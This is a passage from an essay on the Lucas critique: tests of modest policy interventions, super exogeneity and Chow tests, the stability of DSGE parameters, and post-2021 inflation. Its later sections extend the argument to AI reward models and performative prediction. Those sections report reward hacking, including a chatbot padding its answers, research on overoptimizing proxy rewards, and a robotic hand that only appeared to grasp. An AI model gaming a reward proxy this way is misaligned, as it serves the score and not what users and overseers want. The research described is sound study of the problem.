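In the first row, people's confidence in the low-growth regime falls to 4%, and the change in their beliefs cancels the whole gain in output. The third row has the same total of shocks, but people return to their old beliefs once the shocks end. So a small, persistent intervention can be riskier for a fitted model than a large, brief one. The test gives the right warning in the first three rows. It misses a serious problem in the fourth and gives a false alarm in the fifth, where the two regimes are too similar for a change of belief to matter. These errors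 occur because η* measures only how unusual the policy is, not what people believed beforehand or what other regimes they have in mind.

Leeper and Zha then applied the test to decisions that the Federal Reserve had faced. In October 1990, some Fed officials feared inflation and others feared a recession. The federal funds rate, which the Fed steers, stood at 8.2%. Leeper and Zha compared the path it took, down to 6.9% by January, with a tighter one that rose to 8.95%. For the tighter path, η* was −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices, so it counted as modest. According to their VAR, it would have raised the chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance of inflation below 5½% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. These differences are large enough to matter to the officials. But holding the rate at 8.2% for four years gave an η* of −7.09 for output, so Leeper and Zha would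 not have trusted the VAR's forecast for that policy.

Small decisions can also add up. When Leeper and Zha summed the shocks of the four years to January 1994, η* came to −1.96 for output and 1.94 for unemployment, just inside the limit. They acknowledged that people might have begun to believe in a new, tighter regime. They still judged their forecasts reliable, partly because the shocks showed no consistent direction, but the test alone could not justify that judgement.

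Leeper and Zha also left announcements out of their analysis, although a credible announcement can change beliefs before the central bank acts. Harrison (2014), of the Bank of England, later applied their test to announced paths of interest rates. He used it to check simulations from structural models with rational expectations, because these models also usually assume a single regime and so ignore any doubt about whether it will last.

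### Lucas's remedy under his own critique

In 1982, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon criticized the assumption of a single regime. In the usual exercise, the public believes the old rule is permanent, the government replaces it, and the public then believes the new rule is permanent. This is inconsistent with rational expectations, because the public gave the change no chance of happening. According to Leeper and Zha, the three argued that economists should treat anything that changes unpredictably as random, including the policy rule. People would then always allow for a return to earlier policies.

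The wheat farmers show what difference this makes. Believing each rule permanent, they ordered 1.82 extra harvesters per million dollars when λ was 0.5 and 5.26 when it was 0.9. Now suppose they know that the government has a 10% chance of switching to the other rule each year. The response under either rule is then

c = a + βλ × (the response expected next year),

which gives 2.01 under the first rule and 4.29 under the second. An economist who treats each rule as permanent and uses the formula for two regimes will calculate that β is 0.80. If the government then binds itself to the second rule for good, this economist will predict a response of 4.29, and the true one will be 5.26. The coefficients had depended on how often the government changes rules, which is the kind of error that Lucas found in the older models.

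In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman took up the objection and proposed that economists explain the government's choices as well. They would ask how the economy responds to a change in what the government wants or can afford, with policy as an intermediate step. In the farmers' case, an economist would study what happens when tax revenue falls, working out both the new subsidy rule and the farmers' response to it. Grossman still counted advice among the influences on policy.

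A minister may find this unhelpful, since an economist who can predict the decision seems to have nothing left to recommend. In his Nobel lecture, Sims called the failure to face this difficulty one of the main weaknesses of the econometrics that grew out of Haavelmo's work. He had suggested a way around it in 1982. Policy comes out of arguments among many officials and institutions, and the public cannot tell in advance who will win, so a decision can be deliberate for the officials and still look partly random to everyone else.

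### The structuralists' reply

Structural economists can accept the point about switching and include it in their models. The farmers' a and β are the same whether rules last forever or for ten years on average, so an economist who includes the 10% annual chance of a switch will recover the correct value of β. If the chance is only 1% a year, ignoring it gives an estimate of 0.89, which is close enough for most purposes. But the chance is hard to know, because a country that has changed its rule once or twice in fifty years provides very little evidence about how often it does so.

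They can also point out that a government most needs advice when it is about to do something new. The British banking reform of 1971 was not a modest intervention, and data from the cartel years could not show its effects. Sims conceded that choosing among regimes requires a model of expectations. He also thought the assumption of rational expectations was least unrealistic when used to study the long-run effects of a rule that a government keeps for years, since people can learn to live with it by trial and error. Leeper and Zha's evidence about which interventions are safe comes from a structural model, with assumptions about how firms set prices and how the public learns. Without such a model, there is no particular reason to set the threshold at 2.

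Sims gave a good reason to doubt that rational expectations is the cautious assumption. In a game where one player's loss is the other's gain, it is safe to assume that your opponent understands your strategy, because any mistake he makes helps you. But the government does not gain from the public's losses, so a policy that works well if everyone understands it may turn out much worse than expected if they do not.

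Some governments use both kinds of model. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that the French Treasury has a DSGE model, EGEE, and another model, MESANGE, which does not derive behaviour from individual decisions and so remains open to Lucas's critique.

### Building a new rule from measured surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, look for a way to predict the effects of a new rule without a complete structural model. They start from a method that Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, in which an economist imitates a new rule by adding a new policy surprise to the old rule in every period. But the people in the calculation keep expecting the old rule to return. McKay and Wolf avoid this by using several kinds of surprise, all of which people learn about at the start. One is an immediate change in the interest rate, and another,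 a "news shock", is an announcement that the rate will change later.

Suppose oil prices jump and the central bank responds by raising its interest rate one point for two quarters. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had left the rate alone. The figures are invented, and inflation is measured in points above the target.

| | Interest rate, first quarter | Interest rate, second quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, second quarter |
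|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the existing rule | +1 | +1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Surprise rise, first quarter only | +1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Rise in the second quarter, announced in the first | 0 | +1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Oil shock with the rate unchanged | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The economist can estimate the first three rows from past data and calculate the last by subtracting the second and third from the first. The older method uses only the second row. It removes the first-quarter rise in the interest rate while people still expect a rise in the second quarter, so it puts first-quarter inflation at 2.6. This leaves out 0.4, the effect of people knowing in advance that the rate will not rise. For a rule that ties the interest rate to inflation, the economist solves for the sizes of the two surprises that make the rule hold in both quarters.

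The method assumes that policy affects people only through the current and expected future path of the policy instrument, here the interest rate. A firm that expects rates of 4% this year and 3% next year must behave the same way whether those rates follow from a rule or from a string of exceptions to one. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy this condition, including the Smets-Wouters model and newer ones with many kinds of household. In these models, the method gives the right answer even if the economist doesn't know the values of the structural parameters or which of the models is true. This again follows Marschak's Maxim, since the economist measures only the combination of parameters needed to answer the question.

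The assumption fails when people learn from policy something the central bank knows and they do not. A rise in interest rates may lead firms to think the bank has seen signs of inflation, and how strongly they draw that conclusion depends on the rule the bank follows. McKay and Wolf give Lucas's 1972 model as an example. In his later version, with sellers in separate towns, a change in policy alters how much a seller learns from a high price in his town. The method would therefore not work for the economy Lucas used to discredit the Phillips curve.

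McKay and Wolf also assume that effects are proportional to the size of the surprise. They consider this acceptable for comparing rules that differ in how they respond to booms and slumps, but not for evaluating a change in the inflation target.

The available data also limit the method. Imitating a rule that shapes interest rates over twenty quarters may require twenty distinct surprises, and McKay and Wolf used two. Their first series consists mostly of short-lived changes in interest rates and their second of more gradual ones. They chose the mixture that came closest to satisfying each new rule and reported how far it fell short. For shocks to the cost of investment goods, they could imitate a rule based on inflation and output fairly well, but not a fixed interest rate, because rates in their best approximation still fell considerably. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What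 We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, return to the method and its use of news shocks. These shocks are hard to measure because an economist has to establish what people learned about future policy and when.

Later work has used related methods to compare particular interest rate paths. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), a sequence of policy shocks can reproduce any chosen path within a fixed linear model, but this is "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". The accuracy of the prediction again depends on whether people see the path as a departure within a stable regime or as a new way of making policy.

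*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a procedure for choosing policy from such predictions and acknowledges the same limitation. If the central bank needs to surprise people in the same direction quarter after quarter, those who look ahead will notice that the surprises are no longer random and change their expectations. The paper uses Leeper and Zha's defence that the public will take a long time to notice if the surprises are small. A bank that used the procedure at every meeting would have to add up its surprises over several years, as Leeper and Zha did for 1990 to 1994, because the total might not be small even if each surprise was.

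## Tests of whether structural and fitted models survive a change of policy

Sims and the structural economists disagreed partly about how much fitted coefficients change when a government adopts a new rule. If they change by a few hundredths, a regularly refitted VAR is good enough for most purposes, but if they change a great deal, even fairly ordinary advice needs a structural model. Economists have tried to measure the change by looking for breaks in their equations around dates when policy changed. Much of this work concerns the United States after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its operating procedures and began to respond much more strongly to inflation.

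### Breaks that should come together

The usual test is for super exogeneity, a property that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. A policy variable is super exogenous for a behavioural equation if economists can estimate the equation without modelling how the government sets the variable, and if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the government starts setting it differently. Lucas expected the second condition to fail, so passing the test is evidence that his critique does not apply to that equation.

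For the wheat farmers, an economist would first fit xₜ = λxₜ₋₁ + noise to the subsidy record and look for a date when λ changed. Suppose λ rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in 1990. The economist would then fit the farmers' equation, yₜ = c·xₜ, to the whole period and check whether c is constant. Finally, the economist would add a term that equals the subsidy from 1990 onward and zero before, and test whether it helps explain orders for harvesters. If farmers know the rule and look ahead, with β at 0.9, its coefficient should be 3.44, the difference between 5.26 and 1.82. If they respond only to this year's subsidy, the coefficient should be zero.

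A coefficient of zero would be hard to reconcile with forward-looking farmers after such a large change in λ, but it would mean little after a small one. If λ rises only to 0.55, c rises from 1.82 to 1.98. With a standard error of 0.1 on each estimate, a conventional test would detect that difference about one time in five. The chance of detecting a real change is called the test's power.

If the farmers' equation breaks in 1990, when the subsidy rule changed, that does not prove Lucas right. A cheaper harvester might have come on the market that same year, and either change could have caused the break. The economist can rule out the rule change as the cause if the equation breaks in a year when the rule stayed the same.

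The equation may also have been wrong from the start. Suppose that the true relation is a curve, because farmers run out of land and order fewer extra machines per million dollars as the subsidy grows. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly doubles the typical size of the subsidy's departures from its usual level, so a straight line fitted after 1990 will have a different slope from one fitted before, even if no farmer ever considers next year's subsidy. In that case the policy change has exposed a misspecification, and an equation that allowed for the curve would have survived it.

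An economist can choose break dates that favour the result he wants. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, removed much of this discretion. Their procedure tries a separate marker for each period in the policy equation, keeps the markers that are statistically significant, and tests whether they also matter in the behavioural equation. They concentrated on shifts in the average level of a policy variable, because changes that leave the average alone are hard to detect. In the farmers' case, when λ changes, orders still vary around the same average, only more widely. But if the government permanently raises the subsidy by $10 million a year, forward-looking farmers order 100 extra harvesters a year, while the equation fitted under the old rule predicts 18, a difference that is easy to detect.

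### Reviews that found little support

Carlo Favero and Hendry reviewed the tests in 1992 and concluded that the critique had little force in practice. For *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the database recorded whether each article was theoretical or empirical, and whether it discussed the critique in substance, mentioned it in passing or assumed it was valid. Ericsson and Irons found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also reported numerous studies in which a relation had passed tests of super exogeneity, and added their own example from British money demand, over which Hendry had earlier quarrelled with the Bank of England.

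*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a quantitative review of the same literature, found more disagreement among the studies. It attributed the critique's apparent successes to misspecified models and their treatment of expectations. After discounting models with questionable specifications, it found no remaining support for the critique.

A money-demand equation that stays constant through a change of policy shows that the Lucas critique did not matter for that equation and that change. Ericsson and Irons go too far when they describe such results as refuting the critique. Lucas's argument concerned equations that depend on forecasts of policy, and people may not need to forecast much to decide how much cash to hold this month. Still, Lucas's followers had treated instability as the normal case, and twenty years of research should have found more than a handful of examples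 if they were right.

Some economists replied by asking whether the tests could have detected instability if it existed. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) built an artificial economy in which the critique was true by construction and quantitatively important. He then applied the super exogeneity test to data from this economy and found that it could not detect the problem in small samples. If that holds for real economies, a survey of published tests would find little support for the critique whether or not it mattered.

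### How far the coefficients should have moved

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, noted that the evidence looked contradictory. Most studies of the Federal Reserve's interest rate rule found that it had changed in recent decades, yet VARs and similar models estimated over the same period often looked stable. He proposed that the models' coefficients had moved only slightly, perhaps because the changes in policy were small or because the coefficients depend only weakly on policy.

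Rudebusch's model has an equation for the output gap, one for inflation and one for the central bank's rule. In the first two, people give weight to both the recent past and rational forecasts. For models of this kind, Lansing and Trehan had already derived a formula for how much of an output gap carries over into the next quarter in a fitted equation. Rudebusch used it to measure the effect of a new rule. The table gives the results for two rules. Under the weak rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and by 0.5 for each point of the output gap. Under the strong rule, the figures are 2.5 and 1. The difference between the rules is about as large as the changes economists have estimated for the United States.

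| Weight on forecasts (inflation, output, interest rate) | Carry-over, weak rule | Carry-over, strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch considered the two middle rows realistic because their weights lie within the range of published estimates. With 60 quarters of data under each rule, the difference between two such coefficients would have a sampling error of about 0.1. A test would therefore usually miss a change from 0.92 to 0.88, and would often miss one from 0.87 to 0.79.

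The second of these changes could still matter to a central bank. If output is 3% above normal and nothing else happens, a carry-over of 0.87 leaves it about 1.7% above normal after a year, while 0.79 leaves it about 1.2% above. A fitted model can therefore pass a stability test and still produce forecasts that are wrong by enough to matter.

Rudebusch simulated data from an estimated model with forward-looking households and firms, changing the policy rule as the Federal Reserve seemed to have changed it. He then fitted a popular backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested it for stability. The fitted model stayed largely stable, even when he varied how far ahead people looked. In 1989, Taylor had reported a similarly modest effect of policy change after simulating an estimated model under fixed and floating exchange rates.

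This conflicts with Lindé's finding that the critique mattered a great deal in his artificial economy. Rudebusch objected that the economy came from a type of business-cycle model that reproduces actual fluctuations poorly, and that its central bank controlled the money supply. He also thought its consumption and money-demand equations were too simple to be of much current interest. These are good reasons to prefer an estimated model for judging the size of the effect, but they do not weaken Lindé's warning about the test, because a test that misses a large effect in one economy is unlikely to be reliable in another.

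### Why a test might miss the Volcker change

Lubik and Surico (2006) argued in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that the earlier simulations had left out the most important feature of the policy change. Before 1979, by many estimates, the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by less than one point for each one-point rise in inflation. The real cost of borrowing therefore fell as inflation rose, which encouraged spending and pushed inflation higher. Under such a rule, many different paths of inflation are consistent with rational expectations, a condition called indeterminacy. Rudebusch had excluded this possibility by adjusting the estimated response to inflation upward.

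A small model of theirs shows how much this can matter. An economic variable x and a policy variable y follow

xₜ = a·Eₜxₜ₊₁ + b·Eₜyₜ₊₁ + ε₁ₜ,
yₜ = c·xₜ + ε₂ₜ,

where a and b describe behaviour, c is the policy rule, and the two ε terms are random shocks. Let a and b both be 0.5. For any c between 0 and 1, the only stable solution is that x equals this period's shock. A change in c from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore has no effect at all on the behaviour of x, although people are looking ahead and policy has changed. If c rises to 1.5, the solution is no longer unique, and 0.8 of last period's x carries over into this one. So a fitted equation for x could survive a long series of policy changes and then fail at the next one. A record of stability tells an economist little unless the new policy falls within the range of the old ones.

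Lubik and Surico simulated the American case with a standard sticky-price model. In the first period, the central bank raises its interest rate by 0.4 points in the long run for each point of inflation, and in the second it raises the rate by 1.5 points. The bank also changes how strongly it responds to output and how quickly it adjusts the rate, but the parameters for households and firms stay the same. Each simulated history has 82 quarters under the old rule and 61 under the new one, to match the real data. Lubik and Surico fitted a backward-looking model to each period and repeated the exercise 20,000 times.

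The standard check in this literature is the Chow test. It compares the errors from one equation fitted to all the data with the errors from separate equations for the two periods:

Chow = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂)/m] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂)/(T − k)].

RSS is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums from the separate equations, m is the number of coefficients that the single equation forces to be equal, and T − k adjusts for the number of observations and coefficients. A large test statistic means that the separate equations fit much better, which suggests that the coefficients have changed.

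The formula assumes that the equation's random errors are the same size in both periods. In the simulations, the new policy roughly halved them, with the typical error falling from 1.79 to 0.88 in the output equation and from 1.55 to 0.65 in the inflation equation. The larger errors from the first period dominate the denominator, which makes it hard to detect a shift that would be clear against the smaller errors of the second. Lubik and Surico rescaled the data to correct for this. They also set each test's threshold by running simulations with no change of policy, so that every test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

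| Equation | Chow test finds a break | Corrected test finds a break | Corrected test, 150 quarters under each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% |

The super exogeneity test did no better than the Chow test, with detection rates of 2% for output and 9% for inflation. Correcting the test raised these rates to 11% and 46%. If a hundred economists had each applied the uncorrected test to an inflation equation from this simulated economy, about ninety would have wrongly reported that the critique did not apply. The studies in the earlier reviews covered many other relations and countries, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but a count of negative results is very weak evidence against the critique until the power of the tests is known.

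In the output equation, by contrast, the test rarely finds a break, even with the correction and longer samples. Lubik and Surico allow that the new rule may have little effect on this equation, much as Sims or Leeper and Zha would have expected. The effect on inflation depends heavily on indeterminacy. When they simulated a change in the response to inflation from 1.5 to 2.5, which keeps the solution unique throughout, the corrected test found a break in the inflation equation only 23% of the time.

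In actual American data for 1960 to 2005, Chow tests found no break in the output or inflation equation. Tests that allowed for changing errors found breaks in both, and in the interest rate equation. The estimated dates are the third quarter of 1980 for the policy rule, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output, with no convincing sign of further breaks. The order fits Lucas's account, in which behaviour changes after policy does, although other events during the almost three years between the first and last breaks could also explain the later ones.

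Smaller shocks in the 1980s would also have made the economy calmer and changed the size of the errors, so critics of the critique could attribute both to luck. Lubik and Surico tested this explanation by keeping the strong rule throughout and shrinking only the shocks. Smaller shocks could reproduce the fall in volatility, but the persistence of inflation barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.33. Changing the rule cut persistence from 0.69 to 0.29, consistent with the marked fall that studies had found in real data. This is better evidence that policy was the cause than the coincidence of dates. It still depends on their model being roughly right, since in another model something other than policy might make inflation less persistent.

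### Whether structural equations hold up better

Instability in fitted models is an argument for structural models only if the structural ones are more stable. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) applied the same tests to both kinds. They first looked for changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour between 1966 and 1997. A rule fitted to data up to the third quarter of 1979 had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in that period and 1.85 afterwards. Two formal tests gave weaker evidence of a break. For a break in 1979, one gave a p-value of 0.046 in its most favourable version and the other gave 0.198, and neither found a break when the date was not specified in advance. Estrella and Fuhrer assumed a break in 1979 mainly because they knew what had happened at the Federal Reserve that October.

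Estrella and Fuhrer represented the structural side with two equations from recent research, both derived from optimising behaviour. One was a forward-looking Phillips curve much like the price equation in DSGE models, and the other was a spending equation in which output depends on expected output and the real interest rate. The backward-looking versions use only past values in place of the expectations. These accounted for 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output, while the forward-looking equations did slightly worse than predicting the average every quarter. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that this measure does not entirely suit the method they used for the forward-looking equations, but the gap is very wide.

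They concluded that some forward-looking models may be less stable than the backward-looking models that fit better. Lubik and Surico count this study among those whose tests were too weak to find instability in backward-looking equations. They may be right, but weak tests cannot explain why the forward-looking equations did worse. The more likely reason is misspecification. If an equation misdescribes how firms set prices or form expectations, the error will bias its coefficients, and the bias may change with policy. Deriving the equation from optimising behaviour does not prevent this if firms do not behave as the derivation assumes.

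Other economists have asked whether the parameters of complete DSGE models stay constant. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated such a model on American data. They let some of its parameters drift and assumed that the people in the model knew this could happen. The central bank's rule drifted, as expected. The parameters that govern how often firms reset prices and households reset wages also drifted, and their movements were correlated with inflation.

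This is the weakness in the price equation discussed earlier, since firms may reprice more often when a central bank lets inflation rise. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists constantly criticise this part of DSGE models for varying with policy. The correlation with inflation fits that criticism, but it could also arise because the model leaves out some cause of inflation. In that case, the estimated model can match the data only if its prices are more flexible whenever inflation is high. Records of how often shops change their prices could help separate the two explanations, because they do not depend on the model.

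Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide used simulation to avoid this ambiguity. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters* (2013), they built an economy of many households that differ in wealth and earnings, cannot fully insure themselves, and work either full time or not at all. They then fitted a model with a representative household to the economy's aggregate data under several tax regimes. The fitted model's preference and technology parameters changed with the taxes, although the economy's actual preferences and technology had not. The resulting errors in its policy predictions were large compared with the uncertainty the model implied.

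Suppose, for example, that 70 people out of 100 work at present take-home pay, and a 1% rise in pay would bring in one more, increasing employment by 1.4%. After a tax increase, only 50 work, but more of the others are close to finding a job worth taking, so a 1% rise would bring in two more, increasing employment by 4%. An economist who sees only total employment will conclude that the representative household has become nearly three times as responsive to pay, even though each person's lowest acceptable wage, the structural parameter here, has not changed. To predict the effect of the next tax change, the economist would need to know how these wages are spread across the population.

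### The inflation that began in 2021

American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022 and by 3.0% in the year to June 2023. Unemployment was 3.6% in both months. A stable linear relation between inflation and unemployment cannot account for this, so either something in the relation changed or it was never linear.

One explanation is that the Phillips curve shifted because energy and food prices soared after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and people came to expect more inflation in the short run. The figures partly support this, since inflation without food and energy fell only from 5.9% to 4.8% over the same twelve months. Most of the drop in overall inflation therefore came from prices that the curve is not meant to explain.

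Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued in *It's Baaack* (2023) that the Phillips curve had always been bent. They measured labour market tightness by vacancies per unemployed worker, and found that inflation responds much more strongly when vacancies outnumber unemployed people. In early 2022 there were about two vacancies for each unemployed worker. On this view, a straight line fitted to the slack years after 2008 would have been too flat, and the curve would have seemed to steepen in 2021 without any change in how firms or workers behave. As in the farmers' problem of the missing land, the model was misspecified in a way that did not show in ordinary data.

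In *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation* (2025), Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier dispute the evidence for the bend in the curve. Their earlier work gave the main role to supply shocks and short-run expectations. The country has had few episodes of very scarce labour in modern times, and the latest coincided with the largest supply disruptions in decades. The estimate of the steep section therefore depends heavily on how an economist measures expectations and supply.

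A third possibility is that the curve became steeper because firms reset their prices more often as inflation rose. In that case, it would flatten again once inflation returned to 2%. This is hard to distinguish from a permanent bend in national data, because labour was scarce and inflation was high at the same time.

The episode also may not have involved a change of policy rule. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would let inflation run moderately above 2% for a time after periods below it, and it kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already close to 8%. The public could have read this as a new rule, as a mistake under the old one, or as a response to a pandemic that would not recur. A super exogeneity test needs a dated break in policy, and economists do not agree that there was one.

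Which of these accounts is right affects what a central bank should do when inflation next surges. If the curve is steep whenever labour is scarce, higher interest rates can bring inflation down with few job losses until vacancies are back to normal. If supply shocks caused most of the inflation, much of it would have faded anyway, and using higher rates to remove the rest would lead to more job losses than the experience of 2022–23 suggests.

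## Predictions that change their own data: the fixed-point approach

Companies that build AI systems also fit relations to past data and then act on them. To train a chatbot, for example, a company can show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. It then fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and in the usual formula the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

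1/(1 + e^−(A's score − B's score)),

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of raters should prefer A. Finally, the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Its position resembles that of a government using a fitted Phillips curve:

| Economic policy | AI training and use |
|---|---|
| Fitted relation between inflation and unemployment | Reward model, or any prediction fitted to past data |
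| Change of policy | Training a system on the score, or acting on the prediction |
| Households and firms that respond | Users, raters and the trained system itself |
| High employment and stable prices | Answers that really are good |

The analogy is limited because households respond to a policy according to their own plans, while a chatbot changes because training pushes it toward whatever scores well. Also, a government uses an economist's model only as advice, but a bank's loan-default model may set an applicant's interest rate directly.

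A structural economist would look for features of raters and users that training doesn't change. Researchers in a field called performative prediction instead accept that a model will change its own data, and look for one that accurately predicts the data its use produces.

### Changed raters and untested answers

Suppose raters have compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model extends this pattern, and training produces answers of 2,000 words, which the raters find tedious. They would have disliked such answers from the start, but nobody had shown them any. The reward model failed because training pushed the answers outside the range of its data. An economist makes the same kind of error by extending a straight line fitted to wheat farmers' output, since the farmers will eventually run out of land.

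Now suppose answers stay under 300 words, but the chatbot has learned to pad them. After some months the raters become suspicious of length and begin to prefer the shorter of two answers. This is the case Lucas described, because people have changed their behaviour in response to how the company used their earlier judgements. His sellers did much the same when they learned that a high price usually meant inflation.

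The company can tell the two failures apart by showing raters the original pairs again. If they make the same choices as before, the reward model is scoring answers outside the range of its training data. If their choices have changed more than those of similar raters who never used the new chatbot, their behaviour has changed. Collecting ratings of very long answers would fix the first problem, but if the raters have changed, their new ratings may go out of date again as soon as the company trains on them.

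### Stretching a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the out-of-range failure in isolation, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised against a smaller model, the proxy, and recorded the gold model's scores. Because the gold model stayed fixed, changes in the raters could not explain any failure.

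They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training alters the language model itself. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far the new answers had moved from the old ones, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that

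gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
gold score = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take invented values, best-of-n works best at d = 2, or about 147 answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has gone. They had chosen the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

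Ordinary noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. Lucas's sellers used the same arithmetic when they attributed half of a surprising price to local demand. But such noise can only shrink the gain, not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues put the fall down mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem.

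They also calculated that collecting fresh judgements in k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd·ln k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. That is plausible for a gold model that never changes, but with human raters it is the assumption Lucas attacked, since raters in the fourth round have lived with the products of the first three. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand had learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

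Later work found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which means that long answers cannot have been its only cause.

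A designer would like to know in advance how much optimization a given set of judgements can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research for usually taking the proxy as given and not asking how much divergence its training data could support. Leeper and Zha's test for modest interventions set a limit of this kind for central banks. However, a single limit on KL divergence would not work for all AI training, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

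### Forecasts that come true after publication

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because people react to an influential forecast and so change the events it describes. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts that year, replied that a public forecast can still be correct even when people react to it.

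Take a bank that has a 20% chance of failing if depositors hear nothing. Suppose that every 10 points of published risk frighten enough of them to add 6 points to the true risk:

chance of failure = 20% + 0.6 × forecast.

An analyst who calculates a 20% chance is right until he publishes that forecast, because publishing it raises the chance to 32%. If he publishes 32% instead, the chance rises to 39%. But if he publishes 50%, the chance becomes 50%. Mathematicians call 50% a fixed point because the forecast equals the chance it produces.

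*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the general proof with a single drawing. Let R(p) be the chance of the event after a forecast of p is published. The proof assumes only that R has no jumps. Since R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, R(p) must equal p for some p from 0 to 1.

The result later mattered to macroeconomics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), Muth built on the 1954 proofs, although neither Modigliani nor Simon thought well of rational expectations. Muth's normal price is a fixed point of the same kind.

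Some critics doubt that people react as smoothly as the proof requires. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose published risk of failure is 50% or more, and that a bank has a 10% chance of failing with a rescue and an 80% chance without one. No published forecast can be correct, because any forecast below 50% makes the risk 80%, and any other forecast makes it 10%. Smoothness is easier to defend when thousands of depositors each react at their own threshold. Even so, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

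Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. Given many banks like the one above, an analyst can publish a forecast of 49% for four in seven of them and 51% for the others. Half of the banks then fail, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can, in general, find such predictions efficiently and make them correct on average within many groups at once. The drawback in this example is that the banks with the lower forecast fail eight times as often as the others.

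### Retraining until the data settle

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the fixed-point idea from a single number to machine-learning models, which make a separate prediction for each person. They write D(m) for the distribution of data that results from deploying model m, much as Lucas wrote θ(λ) for behaviour under policy rule λ. They define the performative risk of m as the average of loss(z; m) over D(m), where loss(z; m) measures how badly m performs when the outcome is z.

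"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the average loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

A video app shows how the two can differ. The app shows each user m videos a day, at a cost of m²/2 cents, and each video earns z cents from advertising. Users who see more videos get into the habit of watching to the end, so z averages 10 + 0.25m. The loss is cost minus earnings, or

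m²/2 − zm.

If the company's engineers take the present average of z as given, the best m is equal to that average. Retraining therefore follows the rule

next m = 10 + 0.25 × present m.

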